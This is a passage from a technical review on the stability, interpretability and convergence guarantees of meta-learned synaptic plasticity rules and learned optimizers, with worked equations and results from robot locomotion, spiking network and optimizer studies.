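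Even 384 rules with five coefficients each contain 1,920 numbers. The same rule can also strengthen one connection and weaken another, so a reader needs to know how active the neurons will be to predict its effect. Suppose a merged ABCD rule changes a connection's weight by the product of its two neurons' activities minus 0.2. The weight rises by 0.2 if the activities are 0.5 and 0.8, but falls by 0.15 if they are 0.5 and 0.1.

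### Different rules with the same function

A search can also find one rule when many others would have scored as well. Confavreux and colleagues showed why in a second experiment, with a spiking neuron that had 800 excitatory inputs, which raise its firing rate, and 200 inhibitory inputs, which lower it. Only the inhibitory weights could change, and the search looked for a rule that made the neuron fire five times a second. With ν_pre for the firing rate of the inhibitory inputs and ν_post for that of the neuron, the average weight change is

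α·ν_pre + β·ν_post + G·ν_pre·ν_post

where G combines the Hebbian coefficients. The weights stop changing on average when this is zero, which gives

ν_post = −α·ν_pre / (β + G·ν_pre)

Many combinations of coefficients produce the same firing rate. Here are two constructed examples:

| Rule | α | β | G | Output with inputs at 10 per second | Output with inputs at 20 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
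| No Hebbian term | −1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Hebbian term, no β | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |

If meta-training included only inputs at 10 per second, the two rules would score the same. When the inputs double, the output also doubles under the first rule but stays at 5 under the second. A reader could have predicted this difference from the two formulas.

The length of the lifetime also affected which rule the search found. Confavreux and colleagues gave each rule one minute to bring the neuron to its target before scoring it. The search favoured rules dominated by α and β because these reached the target quickly. Such rules resemble the one in the first row of the table, so the short lifetime may have favoured rules that cope less well when the inputs change.

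*Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules* makes a stronger claim about neurons that learn by Oja's rule. One network learned a rule that imitated the neuron's output, while another was trained to tell the imitation from the original. The two outputs became fairly hard to tell apart, but the weights followed very different paths. The paper's reviewers objected that the comparison used only the neuron's output, so different combinations of inputs and weights could look alike. One reviewer pointed out that two different polynomials can't be equal everywhere, so better data could in principle separate the rules.

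Engineers can record every input and weight in an artificial network, but the outer loop still selects rules only by their scores.

Studying a whole family of rules can make a single rule easier to read. The search in *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules* tracks which coefficients tend to vary together among good rules. In recurrent spiking networks, a higher α usually went with a lower β. These relationships indicate which combinations matter, but only near one solution. According to *Multifidelity Simulation-based Inference for Computationally Expensive Simulators* (2025), a 2023 method found whole families of rules that keep network activity plausible, but needed a great deal of computing.

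The rest of the network affects which rules work. In *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (2023), small changes to an agent's task or network led to significantly different rules. A much wider variety of rules worked when the plastic part sent its output to a fixed motor network. The researchers suggest that the motor network could learn to use any consistent signal, whatever rule produced it. Someone who knew the plasticity rule but not the motor network could not predict how the agent would move.

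### One rule with different results

The same rule can also lead to different weights, depending on what the network experiences. Suppose a neuron's output y is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights start at zero, and the rule is

Δw_i = η · x_i · (1 − y)

This local rule adjusts the weights of active inputs until the output reaches 1. If a neuron first receives only input 1 for a long time, its weights settle at (1, 0). If it first receives only input 2, they settle at (0, 1). When both inputs are then active, the output is 1 in either case and the weights don't change. But if input 1 next appears alone, a neuron that started with input 1 initially responds with 1, while one that started with input 2 initially responds with 0. The formula predicts the output when both inputs are active, but predicting the response to input 1 alone also requires the neuron's history.

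*Memory by accident* describes the same effect in larger networks. It studies plasticity rules that a search had selected only for keeping a spiking network's activity stable. Almost all of these rules also gave the network simple forms of memory, such as recognising familiar inputs, although memory was not part of the meta-objective. Many different sets of weights can stabilise a network, and the set it ends up with depends on its past inputs. Even simple Hebbian rules can form such memories, which last for varying lengths of time.

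Reading the rules one at a time can also be misleading. *Memory by a thousand rules* reports thousands of sets of four rules, one for each type of connection between excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Each set kept its network stable, but most of the rules were unstable on their own. Someone who analysed a single rule might expect activity to grow out of control, without seeing that the other three rules prevent it.

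The result of a plasticity rule can also depend on the starting weights. Akil and Rosenbaum (2020), in *Synaptic Plasticity in Correlated Balanced Networks*, developed a theory of plasticity in networks where excitation and inhibition roughly cancel. Under some rules, the network's initial state determines where the weights settle on a continuous surface of stable solutions.

### What a reader can predict

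A reader who knows the current weights and the signals a rule uses can calculate the next weight change exactly from the rule's formula. The formula can also show whether the rule has a term that opposes weight growth, which Oja's rule has but the ABCD rule lacks. Predicting the final weights also requires information about the inputs.

For a single neuron, a reader who knows the rule's formula and the input correlations can predict the likely outcomes of learning. *Tensor decomposition of higher-order correlations by nonlinear Hebbian plasticity* (2021) analyses a linear neuron that learns slowly and rescales its weights to prevent growth. One of its rules responds to correlations between pairs of inputs and among three inputs. When the three-input part had twice the coefficient of the pair part, the weights almost always settled on the strongest pattern in the three-input correlations.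 Raising the pair coefficient moved them towards the strongest pattern in the pair correlations.

This prediction assumes that the input correlations stay fixed while the neuron learns, but a walking robot changes its own inputs as it moves. A reader who knows every coefficient would still have to simulate the robot and the ground to find out how the weights will change.

Recurrent networks have a similar feedback loop, even without a body. In *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules*, a rule for inhibitory connections with only six adjustable parameters kept the network's activity at the target of ten spikes per second for two minutes, twice as long as the longest lifetime in meta-training. A polynomial rule with more terms also scored well in meta-training, but when the researchers ran it for longer, the activity swung widely around the target and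 some weights rose to the maximum the program allowed.

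## Can the weights of a plastic network be kept stable?

Designers can add a term or an operation that limits the weights whatever coefficients the outer loop chooses, so they don't have to rely on a search to find a stable rule. Bounded weights satisfy only the narrowest of the three meanings of preserving an objective, and some of these methods also change how the network behaves.

### What each device limits

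In this table, w is a weight and y is the activity of the receiving neuron.

| Device | Operation at each step | What it bounds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Subtract λ·w | Each weight, at D/λ if the rest of the update never exceeds D | Unused memories fade |
| Clipping the weight | Set anything beyond ±c to ±c | Each weight, at c | Weights at the limit become indistinguishable |
| Clipping the update | Limit each change to ±ε | Only the speed of change | Slower learning, and weights can still grow forever |
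| Oja-type term | Subtract η·y²·w | The length of a neuron's weight vector, under plain Hebbian learning with small steps | No restraint while the neuron is silent |
| Division by the largest weight (max normalization) | Divide a layer's weights by the largest one, ignoring signs | Every weight in the layer, at 1 | Growth in one weight shrinks all the others |

Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets measured the effect of decay in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*. They grew 50,000 small networks from random genomes and had each one balance a pole for up to 500 steps, with and without plasticity. Among networks that could already balance fairly well, Hebbian learning without decay lowered scores the most, by 85 to 120 points out of 500. Decay mainly protected against such losses. A decay of 0.01 made harmful outcomes three to eight times rarer and barely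 reduced the largest gains. Decay explained less than 5% of the variation in results among these networks, whereas the size and sign of the learning rate explained 22% to 35%.

Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano compared other ways to stabilize the weights in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, published in March 2026. They added each one to the ABCD rule in a network that controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Clipping each update worked best with a limit of 5, which would still let a weight reach 5,000 in 1,000 steps. An Oja-type term kept the weights from diverging, but some became large and the weights never settled. Neither method scored as well as dividing the weights by the largest one.

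Oja's term works poorly here, probably because the amount it subtracts, y²·w, almost disappears when the receiving neuron is nearly silent, while the ABCD rule can still increase the weight by a constant D. With D = 0.1 and y = 0.1, the two balance only at a weight of 10, and with y = 0 they never balance.

Oja-type terms have done better alongside an error signal. In *Oja's plasticity rule overcomes challenges of training neural networks under biological constraints*, Shervani-Tabar, Mirhoseini and Rosenbaum (2025) added an Oja term to backpropagation and trained networks on 5,000 handwritten digits, shown one at a time. The term slightly reduced accuracy in a five-layer network but clearly improved it in a ten-layer one, where it kept the overall strength of activity similar from layer to layer. They proved that Oja's rule has this effect in linear networks, but the evidence for nonlinear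 networks is experimental. When they meta-learned a rule from several candidate terms, the result included an Oja term and decay, and outperformed backpropagation when each network had only 100 training images. Their version of Oja's term uses the activity of other neurons in the layer, so it isn't strictly local.

### Normalization on real robots

Max normalization isn't local either, since each connection's update depends on the largest weight in its layer. It also means that increasing one weight can shrink the others. Suppose a layer has weights of 1, 0.5 and −0.2, and the rule adds 1 to the first. After division by 2, the weights are 1, 0.25 and −0.1. Ten such updates would shrink the other two weights about a thousandfold, even if the rule never changed them directly.

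Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, compared two ways of normalizing a layer's weights. One divides them by the largest weight. The other subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread. The second method fixes the spread but not the largest weight, so in their biggest input layer, with 1,728 weights, a single weight could in principle still exceed 40. Dividing by the largest weight produced better walking in simulation, so they used that method on physical robots.

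In simulation, the plastic networks were no better than networks with fixed weights. But the real six-legged beetle robot walked at about 7 centimetres per second with the fastest plastic network, and barely moved in 20 seconds with a feedforward network or an LSTM. A gecko-like robot with a plastic network walked at 12 centimetres per second on flat ground, 6 on uneven blocks and 4 with both front legs locked. It had not been trained on uneven ground or with damage.

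When the researchers lifted the beetle robot off the floor, its legs stopped moving and its weights stopped cycling. Both resumed when its feet touched the ground again, so the weight cycle depended on ground contact as well as on the rule. Leung and colleagues chose between the normalizations by performance in training episodes of 500 steps, so the comparison doesn't show which would stay reliable for longer.

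### Cycles and fixed points

Dittrich and colleagues studied how the weights change once normalization has bounded them. Their networks had 16 hidden neurons and a separate ABCD rule for each connection, and the weights started at random values. Without normalization, the weights on HalfCheetah grew without limit. With normalization, they stayed between −1 and 1, and the average score rose from 3,370 to 6,385.

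The weights did not settle, however. They oscillated at the same main frequencies as the motor commands, about 4 and 8 times a second. When the researchers froze the weights mid-run by pausing the updates, the runner could no longer move. The changing weights helped produce the gait, so an operator could not have made this network safe by freezing it.

The researchers then made two changes. They updated the weights less often than the network chose actions, and they gave the rule a moving average of each neuron's recent activity instead of its current value. At 20 steps per second, a window of 20 steps covers about four cycles of a 4-hertz gait. The rises and falls largely cancel, which probably explains why the weights stopped following the gait. The table shows the share of test runs that met the researchers' criterion for convergence to a fixed point:

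| Averaging window | 20 updates per second | 10 per second | 5 per second | 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (no averaging) | 21.4% | 21.9% | 64.4% | 99.9% |
| 4 steps | 36.6% | 55.0% | 81.7% | 99.9% |
| 10 steps | 66.0% | 75.7% | 94.4% | 99.9% |
| 20 steps | 92.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

These percentages probably overstate how often the weights stopped changing. A run counted as converged if the average weight change after the first 5% of the run was less than 90% of the average during that 5%. A run whose weights kept changing at 85% of their initial rate would therefore have counted as converged. Each percentage covers 1,440 test runs, but these came from only 16 evolutionary searches.

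The plots of individual networks are stronger evidence. In the best network with five updates per second and a window of 10 steps, the weights jumped early in the run and then stayed nearly constant. Freezing them had only a minor effect on reward. The weights reached the same small region from five different random starts. In another test, the runner hit a 50-kilogram pendulum that was absent in training. Its weights changed briefly, its gait recovered, and the weights returned almost exactly to their earlier values. This combination of settings also gave the highest average score on HalfCheetah, 7,394, so stability did not reduce performance.

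Networks of this kind would be much easier to check, because developers could let the weights settle, save them and test them like those of an ordinary network. The coefficients also determined where the weights settled. Loading coefficients evolved for a different running speed moved the weights to a different fixed point.

The result was weaker on a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. With updates at every step, 22 of 30 evolutionary runs produced a robot that kept walking, and the weights cycled in all 22. With slower, averaged updates, 25 of 30 runs produced a walking robot, but the weights reached a fixed point in only 9 and cycled in the other 16. The criterion was stricter for this robot, requiring the later changes to be less than 40% of the early ones.

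Fixed points disappeared when the robots had to cope with permanent damage, where adaptation mattered most. The researchers evolved rules for a four-legged robot with an intact body or a shortened front leg, then tested it with a shortened rear leg. All the networks cycled, even with slow updates and a window of 20 steps, the settings that had produced fixed points on an undamaged runner. The networks scored well below a standard reinforcement learning method on the familiar bodies but above it on the unfamiliar ones.

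Dittrich and colleagues infer that, in their setting, evolution tuned a system in which weights and movement drive each other, rather than creating a mechanism that learns. The freezing test supports this for the networks that updated at every step. They did not keep walking after the updates stopped, as they should have if they had learned a gait and stored it in their weights. The rules did turn random weights into working controllers and cope with damage that was absent from meta-training, but a coupled oscillator can do this without learning, because a changed body changes the sensor readings and so alters the rhythm.

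The longest runs in the paper lasted 50 seconds, or 1,000 steps, and no reported test ran longer than a training episode. Normalization would prevent the weight growth that may have contributed to the failures Schmidgall and Hays saw beyond the training horizon, but it is unknown whether this would also keep the robots walking.

### Contraction

A mathematical guarantee could cover lifetimes that nobody has time to test. Most of the relevant proofs show that a system is contracting, which means that any two of its trajectories approach each other at an exponential rate. Consider a single weight that follows

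w(t+1) = 0.9 · w(t) + u(t)

where u is an input. Two copies that start at 5 and −3 and receive the same inputs begin 8 apart. The inputs cancel when one copy is subtracted from the other, so the gap shrinks by 10% at every step and is about 0.04 after 50 steps. This holds for any sequence of inputs. If the input is constant, every copy ends at the same value, and if it repeats, every copy ends in the same cycle.

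Bounded weights aren't necessarily contracting. Under Oja's rule, the synapse that drove the wheel settled at 1 from a start of 0.1 and at −1 from a start of −0.1, so a gap of 0.2 grew to 2. Adding decay makes the system contracting only if the decay outweighs the feedback from the weights to the activity that changes them. Suppose the input in the example is 0.2·tanh(w). The weight can't stay above 2 in size, but near zero each step multiplies it by about 1.1, so copies on either side of zero move apart. With 0.05·tanh(w), the multiplier never exceeds 0.95, and the system is contracting.

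Centorrino, Bullo and Russo (2022), in *Modeling and Contractivity of Neural-Synaptic Networks with Hebbian Learning*, worked out how much decay is enough for whole networks. In their main model, the activity x and the weights W change continuously:

rate of change of x_i = −c_n · x_i + Σ_j W_ij · φ(x_j) + input

rate of change of W_ij = H_ij · φ(x_i) · φ(x_j) − c_s · W_ij + external signal

Here c_n and c_s are the decay rates of the neurons and the weights. The function φ turns a neuron's internal state into its output, and H_ij is positive for Hebbian connections and negative for anti-Hebbian ones. They assume that φ lies between 0 and some maximum, that its slope lies between 0 and 1, and that all outside signals are bounded. Write φ_max for the largest output, h for the largest H in size, and s for the largest external signal to a weight. Then no weight can stay above

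(h · φ_max² + s) / c_s

in size, and a weight that starts outside this range moves into it. If d is the largest number of connections into any neuron, the network is contracting within its bounds when

c_n · c_s > 3 · d · h · φ_max² + d · s

The example network has six neurons, with d = 2, h = φ_max = 1 and s = 1.5, so the right-hand side is 9. The decay rates are 3.6 and 3.2, and their product, 11.52, exceeds 9, so the network meets the condition. The theorem guarantees that gaps shrink at a rate of at least 0.54, and in simulation they shrank at a rate of 4.10. The condition is therefore conservative, and a network that fails it may still be contracting.

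The requirement gets stricter as the number of connections per neuron grows, so it is severe in larger networks. With 128 inputs per neuron, the same decay rates and no external signal to the weights, h would have to be below 0.03.

An Oja-type term restrains the weights, but adding one makes the test harder to pass. The strength of the restraint depends on activity, which creates another feedback path that the proof must account for. In the six-neuron example, an Oja coefficient of 1 would raise the right-hand side from 9 to about 12.1, so the network would no longer pass.

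### Tracking one number for the whole weight matrix

Kozachkov and Slotine (2022), in *Matrix Measure Flows*, allow a much wider range of plasticity rules but assume that the weights change far more slowly than the neurons' activity. They summarise the weights by a matrix measure, μ(W), which is an upper bound on how quickly the connections can drive two patterns of activity apart. For symmetric weights, one common matrix measure is the largest eigenvalue. If μ(W) stays below a threshold k, which depends on the slope of the activation function, the activity is contracting.

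Suppose the weights change by −γ·W + G, where γ is the decay rate and G is everything else in the rule. Kozachkov and Slotine proved that if μ(G) never exceeds D, then

μ(W) at time t ≤ μ(W) at the start · e^(−γt) + D/γ

The measure therefore falls below k after a finite time if γ is greater than D/k. For a simple anti-Hebbian rule, D is zero, so any amount of decay is enough. This fits Medvid and colleagues' finding that anti-Hebbian rules usually did better than Hebbian ones in competent networks. In a simulation of 100 neurons, anti-Hebbian plasticity turned chaotic activity into activity that settled into the same state from any starting state.

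Hebbian learning needs far more decay. With a learning rate of ν, n neurons and outputs between −1 and 1, the guarantee requires a decay rate γ > ν·n/k. For 100 neurons and k = 1, the decay rate must be more than 100 times the learning rate. Hebbian growth could then never hold a weight above 0.01, so each connection could store very little.

Two papers from April 2026 look for less restrictive stability conditions. *Contracting Neural Networks* uses more information about the activation function, because ignoring it can make stability guarantees too conservative. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* provides contraction certificates for a given weight matrix. A plastic network would need such a certificate for every set of weights it might reach.

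### Do evolved networks meet the assumptions?

The walking networks of Najarro and Risi and of Dittrich and colleagues meet few of these conditions. Their neurons use tanh, which is bounded and has a suitable slope. But tanh can be negative, and the theorem of Centorrino and colleagues excludes negative activity. The ABCD rule has no decay, so c_s is zero and the contraction condition can't hold. A designer could add decay, and the theorem of Kozachkov and Slotine would then cover the remaining ABCD terms as part of G. But many evolved networks update their weights at every step, so their weights don't change much more slowly than their activity.

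Max normalization doesn't fit these theorems either. It acts like decay when the largest weight has risen above 1. But if an update reduces the largest weight to 0.5, normalization doubles every weight in the layer, along with the gap between two networks whose largest weights have both fallen to 0.5.

The robot's body is a more basic obstacle, because both proofs assume that the trajectories being compared receive the same external inputs. Two robots with slightly different weights move differently and so receive different sensor readings. A proof for a walking robot would have to include its legs and their contact with the ground, where forces change abruptly at every footfall.

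A contracting network with a repeating input settles into a repeating cycle, so a repeating weight cycle is compatible with contraction. In the six-neuron example, both activity and weights came to repeat in time with the periodic inputs. But on a robot, the weights help produce the rhythm they follow, so the cycle alone doesn't show whether the whole system is contracting.

### The cost of forgetting

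A contracting network recovers from disturbances such as a corrupted weight, but it also forgets what it has learned unless later inputs repeat it. If two copies of the network have different histories but then receive the same inputs, they become indistinguishable. In the six-neuron example, the guaranteed rate of 0.54 means that any difference between the copies, whether from damage or learning, at least halves every 1.3 units of time and shrinks a thousandfold within 13.

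Contraction also rules out multiple stable states under the same input. The Hopfield network, a recurrent network from 1982, stores each memory as a separate stable state, so it can't be contracting. Contraction doesn't guarantee a good final state either, since the network can reach the same wrong weights from every starting point.

Convergence is better evidence that a network has met its objective when the designers derive the learning rule from that objective. Centorrino, Bullo and Russo (2025), in *Similarity Matching Networks*, studied a network meant to produce similar outputs for similar inputs. It combines Hebbian connections between layers with anti-Hebbian connections within a layer. They proved that its weights converge to an optimal solution from almost every random start, so stable weights in this network mean that it has met its objective. The proof covers a fixed set of data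 and relies on two conjectures that they support with simulations.

### Maintaining a function while connections disappear

A network that loses connections may have to change its remaining weights to keep working. Bell, Duffy and Fairhall searched for rules that allow this in *Discovering plasticity rules that organize and maintain neural circuits*. Their model is based on a brain area that keeps time during the zebra finch's song. Its 25 excitatory and 8 inhibitory neurons had to fire in a reliable sequence, so that a simple decoder could estimate the elapsed time from their activity.

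Each lifetime consisted of 400 activations of 110 milliseconds. In half the networks, connections disappeared at random and weak new ones appeared before every activation. The meta-objective rewarded accurate timing and penalised activity and weight changes. With x and y for the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and x̃ and ỹ for fading records of that activity, the most important terms of the resulting rule were

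rate of change of w = c₀ + c₁·x̃·y − c₂·ỹ·y − c₃·w·ỹ·y

The c₁ term strengthens connections from neurons that fire shortly before the receiving one, which builds the sequence. The constant c₀ strengthens every connection, so a neuron that has lost its inputs gains strength in the remaining ones until it fires again. Its renewed activity then brings in the two negative terms, which stop the growth. For two neurons that fire far apart in time, the weight settles at

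w = c₀ / (c₃·a) − c₂ / c₃, or zero if this is negative

where a is the average of ỹ·y. With c₀ = 1, c₂ = 2 and c₃ = 1, a fairly quiet neuron with a = 0.25 keeps such a connection at a weight of 2, while a more active one with a = 0.5 loses it.

The researchers compared the meta-learned rules with an earlier rule that set hard limits on each connection and on each neuron's total connection strength. They ran 100 networks for 400 activations, fitted the decoder, and then replaced connections at random for another 150 activations, during which each connection had a 90% chance of surviving. The meta-learned rules kept time better under this disruption. Without the disruption, the difference was not statistically reliable. Rules found by a search in which no connections were lost did almost as well, so the advantage may come mainly from having no hard limits, which lets the surviving connections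 grow.

The rules still worked in these tests, which lasted 550 activations, compared with 400 in meta-training. When the search could also adjust connections to and from inhibitory neurons, the networks kept time even better, especially when connections disappeared quickly. After the researchers halved the excitatory input to one neuron, its response largely recovered within about 25 activations.

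The flexibility that allows this recovery also means that the weights have no guaranteed bound. If a neuron stays silent however strong its connections become, for instance because its input neurons have also fallen silent, c₀ will keep strengthening those connections indefinitely.

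## What guarantees can a learned optimizer carry?

Guarantees are easier to prove for a learned optimizer than for a plastic network that controls a robot, because the optimizer acts on a loss function rather than a body, and mathematicians have studied for decades how weight changes affect a loss. Researchers have obtained guarantees by restricting the optimizer's updates, by switching to a trusted optimizer when the learned one does badly, and by collecting statistics from many trial runs.

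### Adding a trusted term to the update

Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, began with a quadratic loss, which is shaped like a bowl. If the lowest point is at w = 0, the loss is

ℓ(w) = ½ · wᵀHw

where the symmetric matrix H describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. The gradient is H·w. Their simplified optimizer combines plain gradient descent, with step size α, and a learned matrix P that multiplies the gradient:

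w(t+1) = w(t) − α·H·w(t) − P·H·w(t)

Collecting the terms gives

w(t+1) = A·w(t), with A = I − (αI + P)·H

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The solution is w = 0, so w(t) is also the remaining error, and every step multiplies it by A. The error shrinks to zero if all the eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in size. Harrison and colleagues showed that none of them exceeds 1 in size if every eigenvalue of P lies between

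−α and 2/λ_max − α

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of H, the steepest curvature of the bowl. They state the theorem for a somewhat wider class of matrices, but their proof works only when P is symmetric.

With a single weight and H = 1, suppose the learned part is P = −0.1, which pushes the weight slightly uphill. Without the trusted gradient term, A is 1.1, and the error grows about 14,000-fold in 100 steps. Adding that term with α = 0.2 lowers A to 0.9, and less than 0.003% of the error remains after 100 steps.

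The trusted term also lowers the upper limit on P from 2 to 1.8. A learned part of P = 1.9 is stable on its own (A = −0.9), but adding α = 0.2 gives A = −1.1, so the weight overshoots further at every step. The trusted term therefore shifts the safe range without widening it. When the steepest curvature λ_max is above 1, dividing the update by the square root of the curvature widens the range by raising the upper limit to 2/√λ_max − α. For λ_max = 100, the first term of that limit rises from 0.02 to 0.2.

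Stability also prevents the exploding gradients that make meta-training unreliable. In the one-weight example, the loss after t steps is proportional to A²ᵗ, and its gradient with respect to P is proportional to t·A²ᵗ⁻¹. After 100 steps from w = 1, the magnitude of that gradient is about 17 billion when A is 1.1 and less than a ten-millionth when A is 0.9. In an experiment with two weights, Harrison and colleagues found that a well-chosen α gave near-optimal results in under 1,000 meta-training steps, while poor choices could take 100 times as many or fail.

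### STAR

Harrison and colleagues used these ideas to modify the 197-parameter optimizer of Metz and colleagues. They named the result STAR, for "stabilized through ample regularization". Each weight changes by

Δw = −c · exp(c·m₁) · s − c · exp(c·m₂) · d / v

where c is 0.001 and s is a trusted step that combines Adam with averages of past gradients. The small network outputs d, m₁ and m₂, and v estimates the typical size of recent gradients. As in the original design, the exponential only scales a step, so the network can't reverse the trusted one. Weight decay in meta-training keeps the network's own parameters small, which discourages large learned updates.

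The network could learn to use d to cancel the trusted step, but this would be fragile. Suppose α is 0.2 and the best total step is 0.05, so the learned part has to be −0.15. If the learned part is 50% too large on an unfamiliar task, the total is −0.025 and the weight moves uphill. STAR has the separate output m₁ so that it can shrink the trusted step directly.

Harrison and colleagues meta-trained STAR on runs of 2,000 steps, and it remained stable for nearly 100 times as many, whereas the original optimizer diverged on runs longer than those it was trained on. A STAR optimizer meta-trained only on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing could also train a Transformer with 175 times as many parameters for five times as many steps. The original diverged on that task and on three others that the paper highlights, while STAR kept reducing the loss and performed about as well as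 Adam with a tuned learning rate.

These results depended on the amount of weight decay, and the best amount varied between tasks. The hand-designed part may also account for much of STAR's performance. Harrison and colleagues tested a version with only the trusted step and a learned step size, and neither this version nor STAR was consistently better across 16 tasks.

The theorem doesn't cover STAR on a deep network, so STAR's stability there is an experimental result. The theorem applies to quadratic losses with a fixed H, but the curvature of a deep network's loss changes as the weights move. Harrison and colleagues note that real training tends to run close to the upper stability limit, where changes in curvature matter most. The theorem also leaves out the optimizer's memory of past gradients, and nothing in the update formula stops d from outweighing the trusted step.

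### Letting the learned part fade

A learned term can carry a stronger guarantee if it has to die away. Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025), in *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees*, start from a trusted algorithm G whose distance from the solution shrinks by at least a fixed factor γ at every step. They add a learned term v:

w(t+1) = G(w(t)) + v(t)

If the size of v(t) also shrinks in proportion to γᵗ, the combined algorithm converges at almost the same rate as G alone. For example, let G multiply the error by 0.9, let the error start at 1, and limit v(t) to 0.9ᵗ. In the worst case, the error after t steps is

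0.9ᵗ + t · 0.9ᵗ⁻¹

The learned term can raise the error to about 4.2 by step 10, but by step 100 the error can't exceed 0.003, whatever v the outer loop produces.

Martin and colleagues also proved that, conversely, every algorithm that converges at that rate can take this form, apart from some unusual ones that keep moving between solutions. The restriction therefore rules out almost nothing except algorithms that converge more slowly or not at all.

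The theorem requires a trusted algorithm that already converges quickly on the whole class of problems. Gradient descent does this on some losses that aren't bowl-shaped, if the gradient always points sufficiently towards a solution, but nobody has shown that the loss of a large language model meets this condition. Martin and colleagues tested their method on systems of linear equations and a control problem. They also describe an earlier method that covers smooth losses in general and outperformed a finely tuned Adam in training neural networks. That method guarantees only that the weights approach a point where the gradient is zero, which may be a poor solution.

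The learned term fades over a run, so the trusted algorithm controls the late part, when VeLO's results worsened. ELO addresses the same weakness through meta-training, but this provides no guarantee for runs longer than those used in meta-training.

### Falling back on a trusted optimizer

A guard leaves the learned optimizer unrestricted and checks its proposals. Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, use the loss itself for the check. In the basic version, each step goes as follows:

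1. The learned optimizer proposes new weights y.
2. Gradient descent with learning rate λ proposes z = w − λ·∇ℓ(w).
3. The program computes the loss at both points.
4. It keeps y if ℓ(y) is lower than ℓ(z), and otherwise keeps z.

With the loss ½w², w = 1 and λ = 0.2, gradient descent would move w to 0.8, where the loss is 0.32. If the learned optimizer would move w to 1.1, where the loss is 0.605, the program rejects the update. If it would move w to 0.3, where the loss is 0.045, the program accepts the update.

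The proof rests on a standard fact about gradient descent. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds L, a gradient step reduces the loss by at least

λ · (1 − λL/2) · ‖∇ℓ(w)‖²

which is positive when λ is below 2/L. The program keeps whichever proposal has the lower loss, so every guarded step achieves at least this reduction, whatever the learned optimizer proposes. If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere, the weights converge to the single best solution. With gradients from random batches of data, the theorem also requires a learning rate that falls over time. On other smooth losses, the inequality shows only that the gradient tends to zero.

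Computing the exact loss at every step would be too slow for a neural network, so the practical version compares the two optimizers less often. Both start from the same weights and take ten steps on the same ten batches. The program then averages each one's loss over ten other batches, continues from the weights with the lower average, and discards the other optimizer's steps. Ten steps are necessary because the learned optimizer in these experiments usually raised the loss considerably before lowering it.

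Vítků and colleagues used the LSTM design of Andrychowicz and colleagues and meta-trained it on 100-step runs with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. On that task, the unguarded optimizer learned quickly but began to diverge after about 1,000 steps. The guarded version kept the fast start and then switched to gradient descent. On a convolutional network, a type designed for images, the learned optimizer diverged almost at once, and the guarded version performed about as well as gradient descent alone. On a task where points lie along two spirals, switching between the learned optimizer and gradient descent eventually worked much better than using either one alone.

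Vítků and colleagues also tested an earlier safeguard for convex problems, by Heaton and colleagues. That method takes an extra gradient step from the learned proposal and accepts the proposal if the step is small enough compared with previous ones, because gradient steps shrink near a solution. It prevented divergence on the digit task but lost much of the learned optimizer's early speed. It diverged on the convolutional networks despite its convergence proof. Vítků and colleagues searched without success for better settings on one of these tasks.

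The loss guard can also fail. With a second learned optimizer, the guarded version did better than either of its parts for about 100,000 steps and then diverged. Vítků and colleagues explain that near the minimum the two losses were too close to compare reliably using ten batches, so the program kept switching to the wrong optimizer. In three other experiments with similar but milder instability, comparing the losses over 2,000 batches removed the instability. The proof assumes that the program compares the true losses, so this failure doesn't contradict it, but a developer who relies on the guarantee has to check that the comparison remains accurate. The fallback must also be stable. In early trials, the guarded optimizer diverged because the learning rate for gradient descent was too high.

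A guard may also reject good proposals. With VeLO, the loss can stall for much of a run and then fall sharply near the end. A guard that compares results every ten steps might replace VeLO with gradient descent during the stall and miss the later drop.

### Statistical guarantees

Testing can also provide a guarantee if the test tasks are a random sample of those the optimizer will face. Suppose a developer runs a finished optimizer on 1,000 new tasks, counting a task as a failure if the loss is still above some limit after a fixed number of steps. If none fail, a standard bound shows, with 99.99% confidence, that the failure rate on further tasks from the same source is below 1%.

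This simple calculation doesn't work for the tasks used in meta-training, because the outer loop chose the optimizer to do well on them. A PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") corrects for that choice. Before seeing any tasks, the developer fixes a prior, a probability distribution over the optimizer's parameters. Meta-training on N tasks then produces a second distribution, typically the learned parameters with some random noise added. Let q be the average failure rate of optimizers drawn from this second distribution on the N tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, their failure rate p on new tasks satisfies

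p ≤ q + √( (D + ln(N/δ)) / (2N) )

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far meta-training has moved the distribution away from the prior. If D is 500 and δ is 0.01, the correction is about 7 percentage points with 50,000 tasks, so an observed failure rate of 5% guarantees a true rate of at most about 12%. With only 500 tasks, the correction is about 71 points and the guarantee is almost worthless.

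In *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Optimization Algorithms*, Sucker and Ochs (2022) introduced what they believe was the first framework of this kind for learned optimizers. It lets a designer trade off the probability of convergence against its speed. They demonstrated it by learning the settings of standard optimizers.

Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, train the optimizer to minimise the bound itself. In one experiment, the optimizer had ten steps to recover a signal of 512 numbers, most of them zero, from 256 noisy measurements. The table shows the error that 90% of tasks stayed below. Each drop of 10 decibels (dB) means the squared error relative to the signal is ten times smaller.

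| Optimizer | Learned parameters | Error in tests | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTA (hand-designed) | 0 | −0.1 dB | None computed |
| LISTA | 3.9 million | −1.3 dB | 0 dB |
| TiLISTA | 131,092 | −30.3 dB | −28 dB |
| ALISTA | 20 | −29.5 dB | −25 dB |
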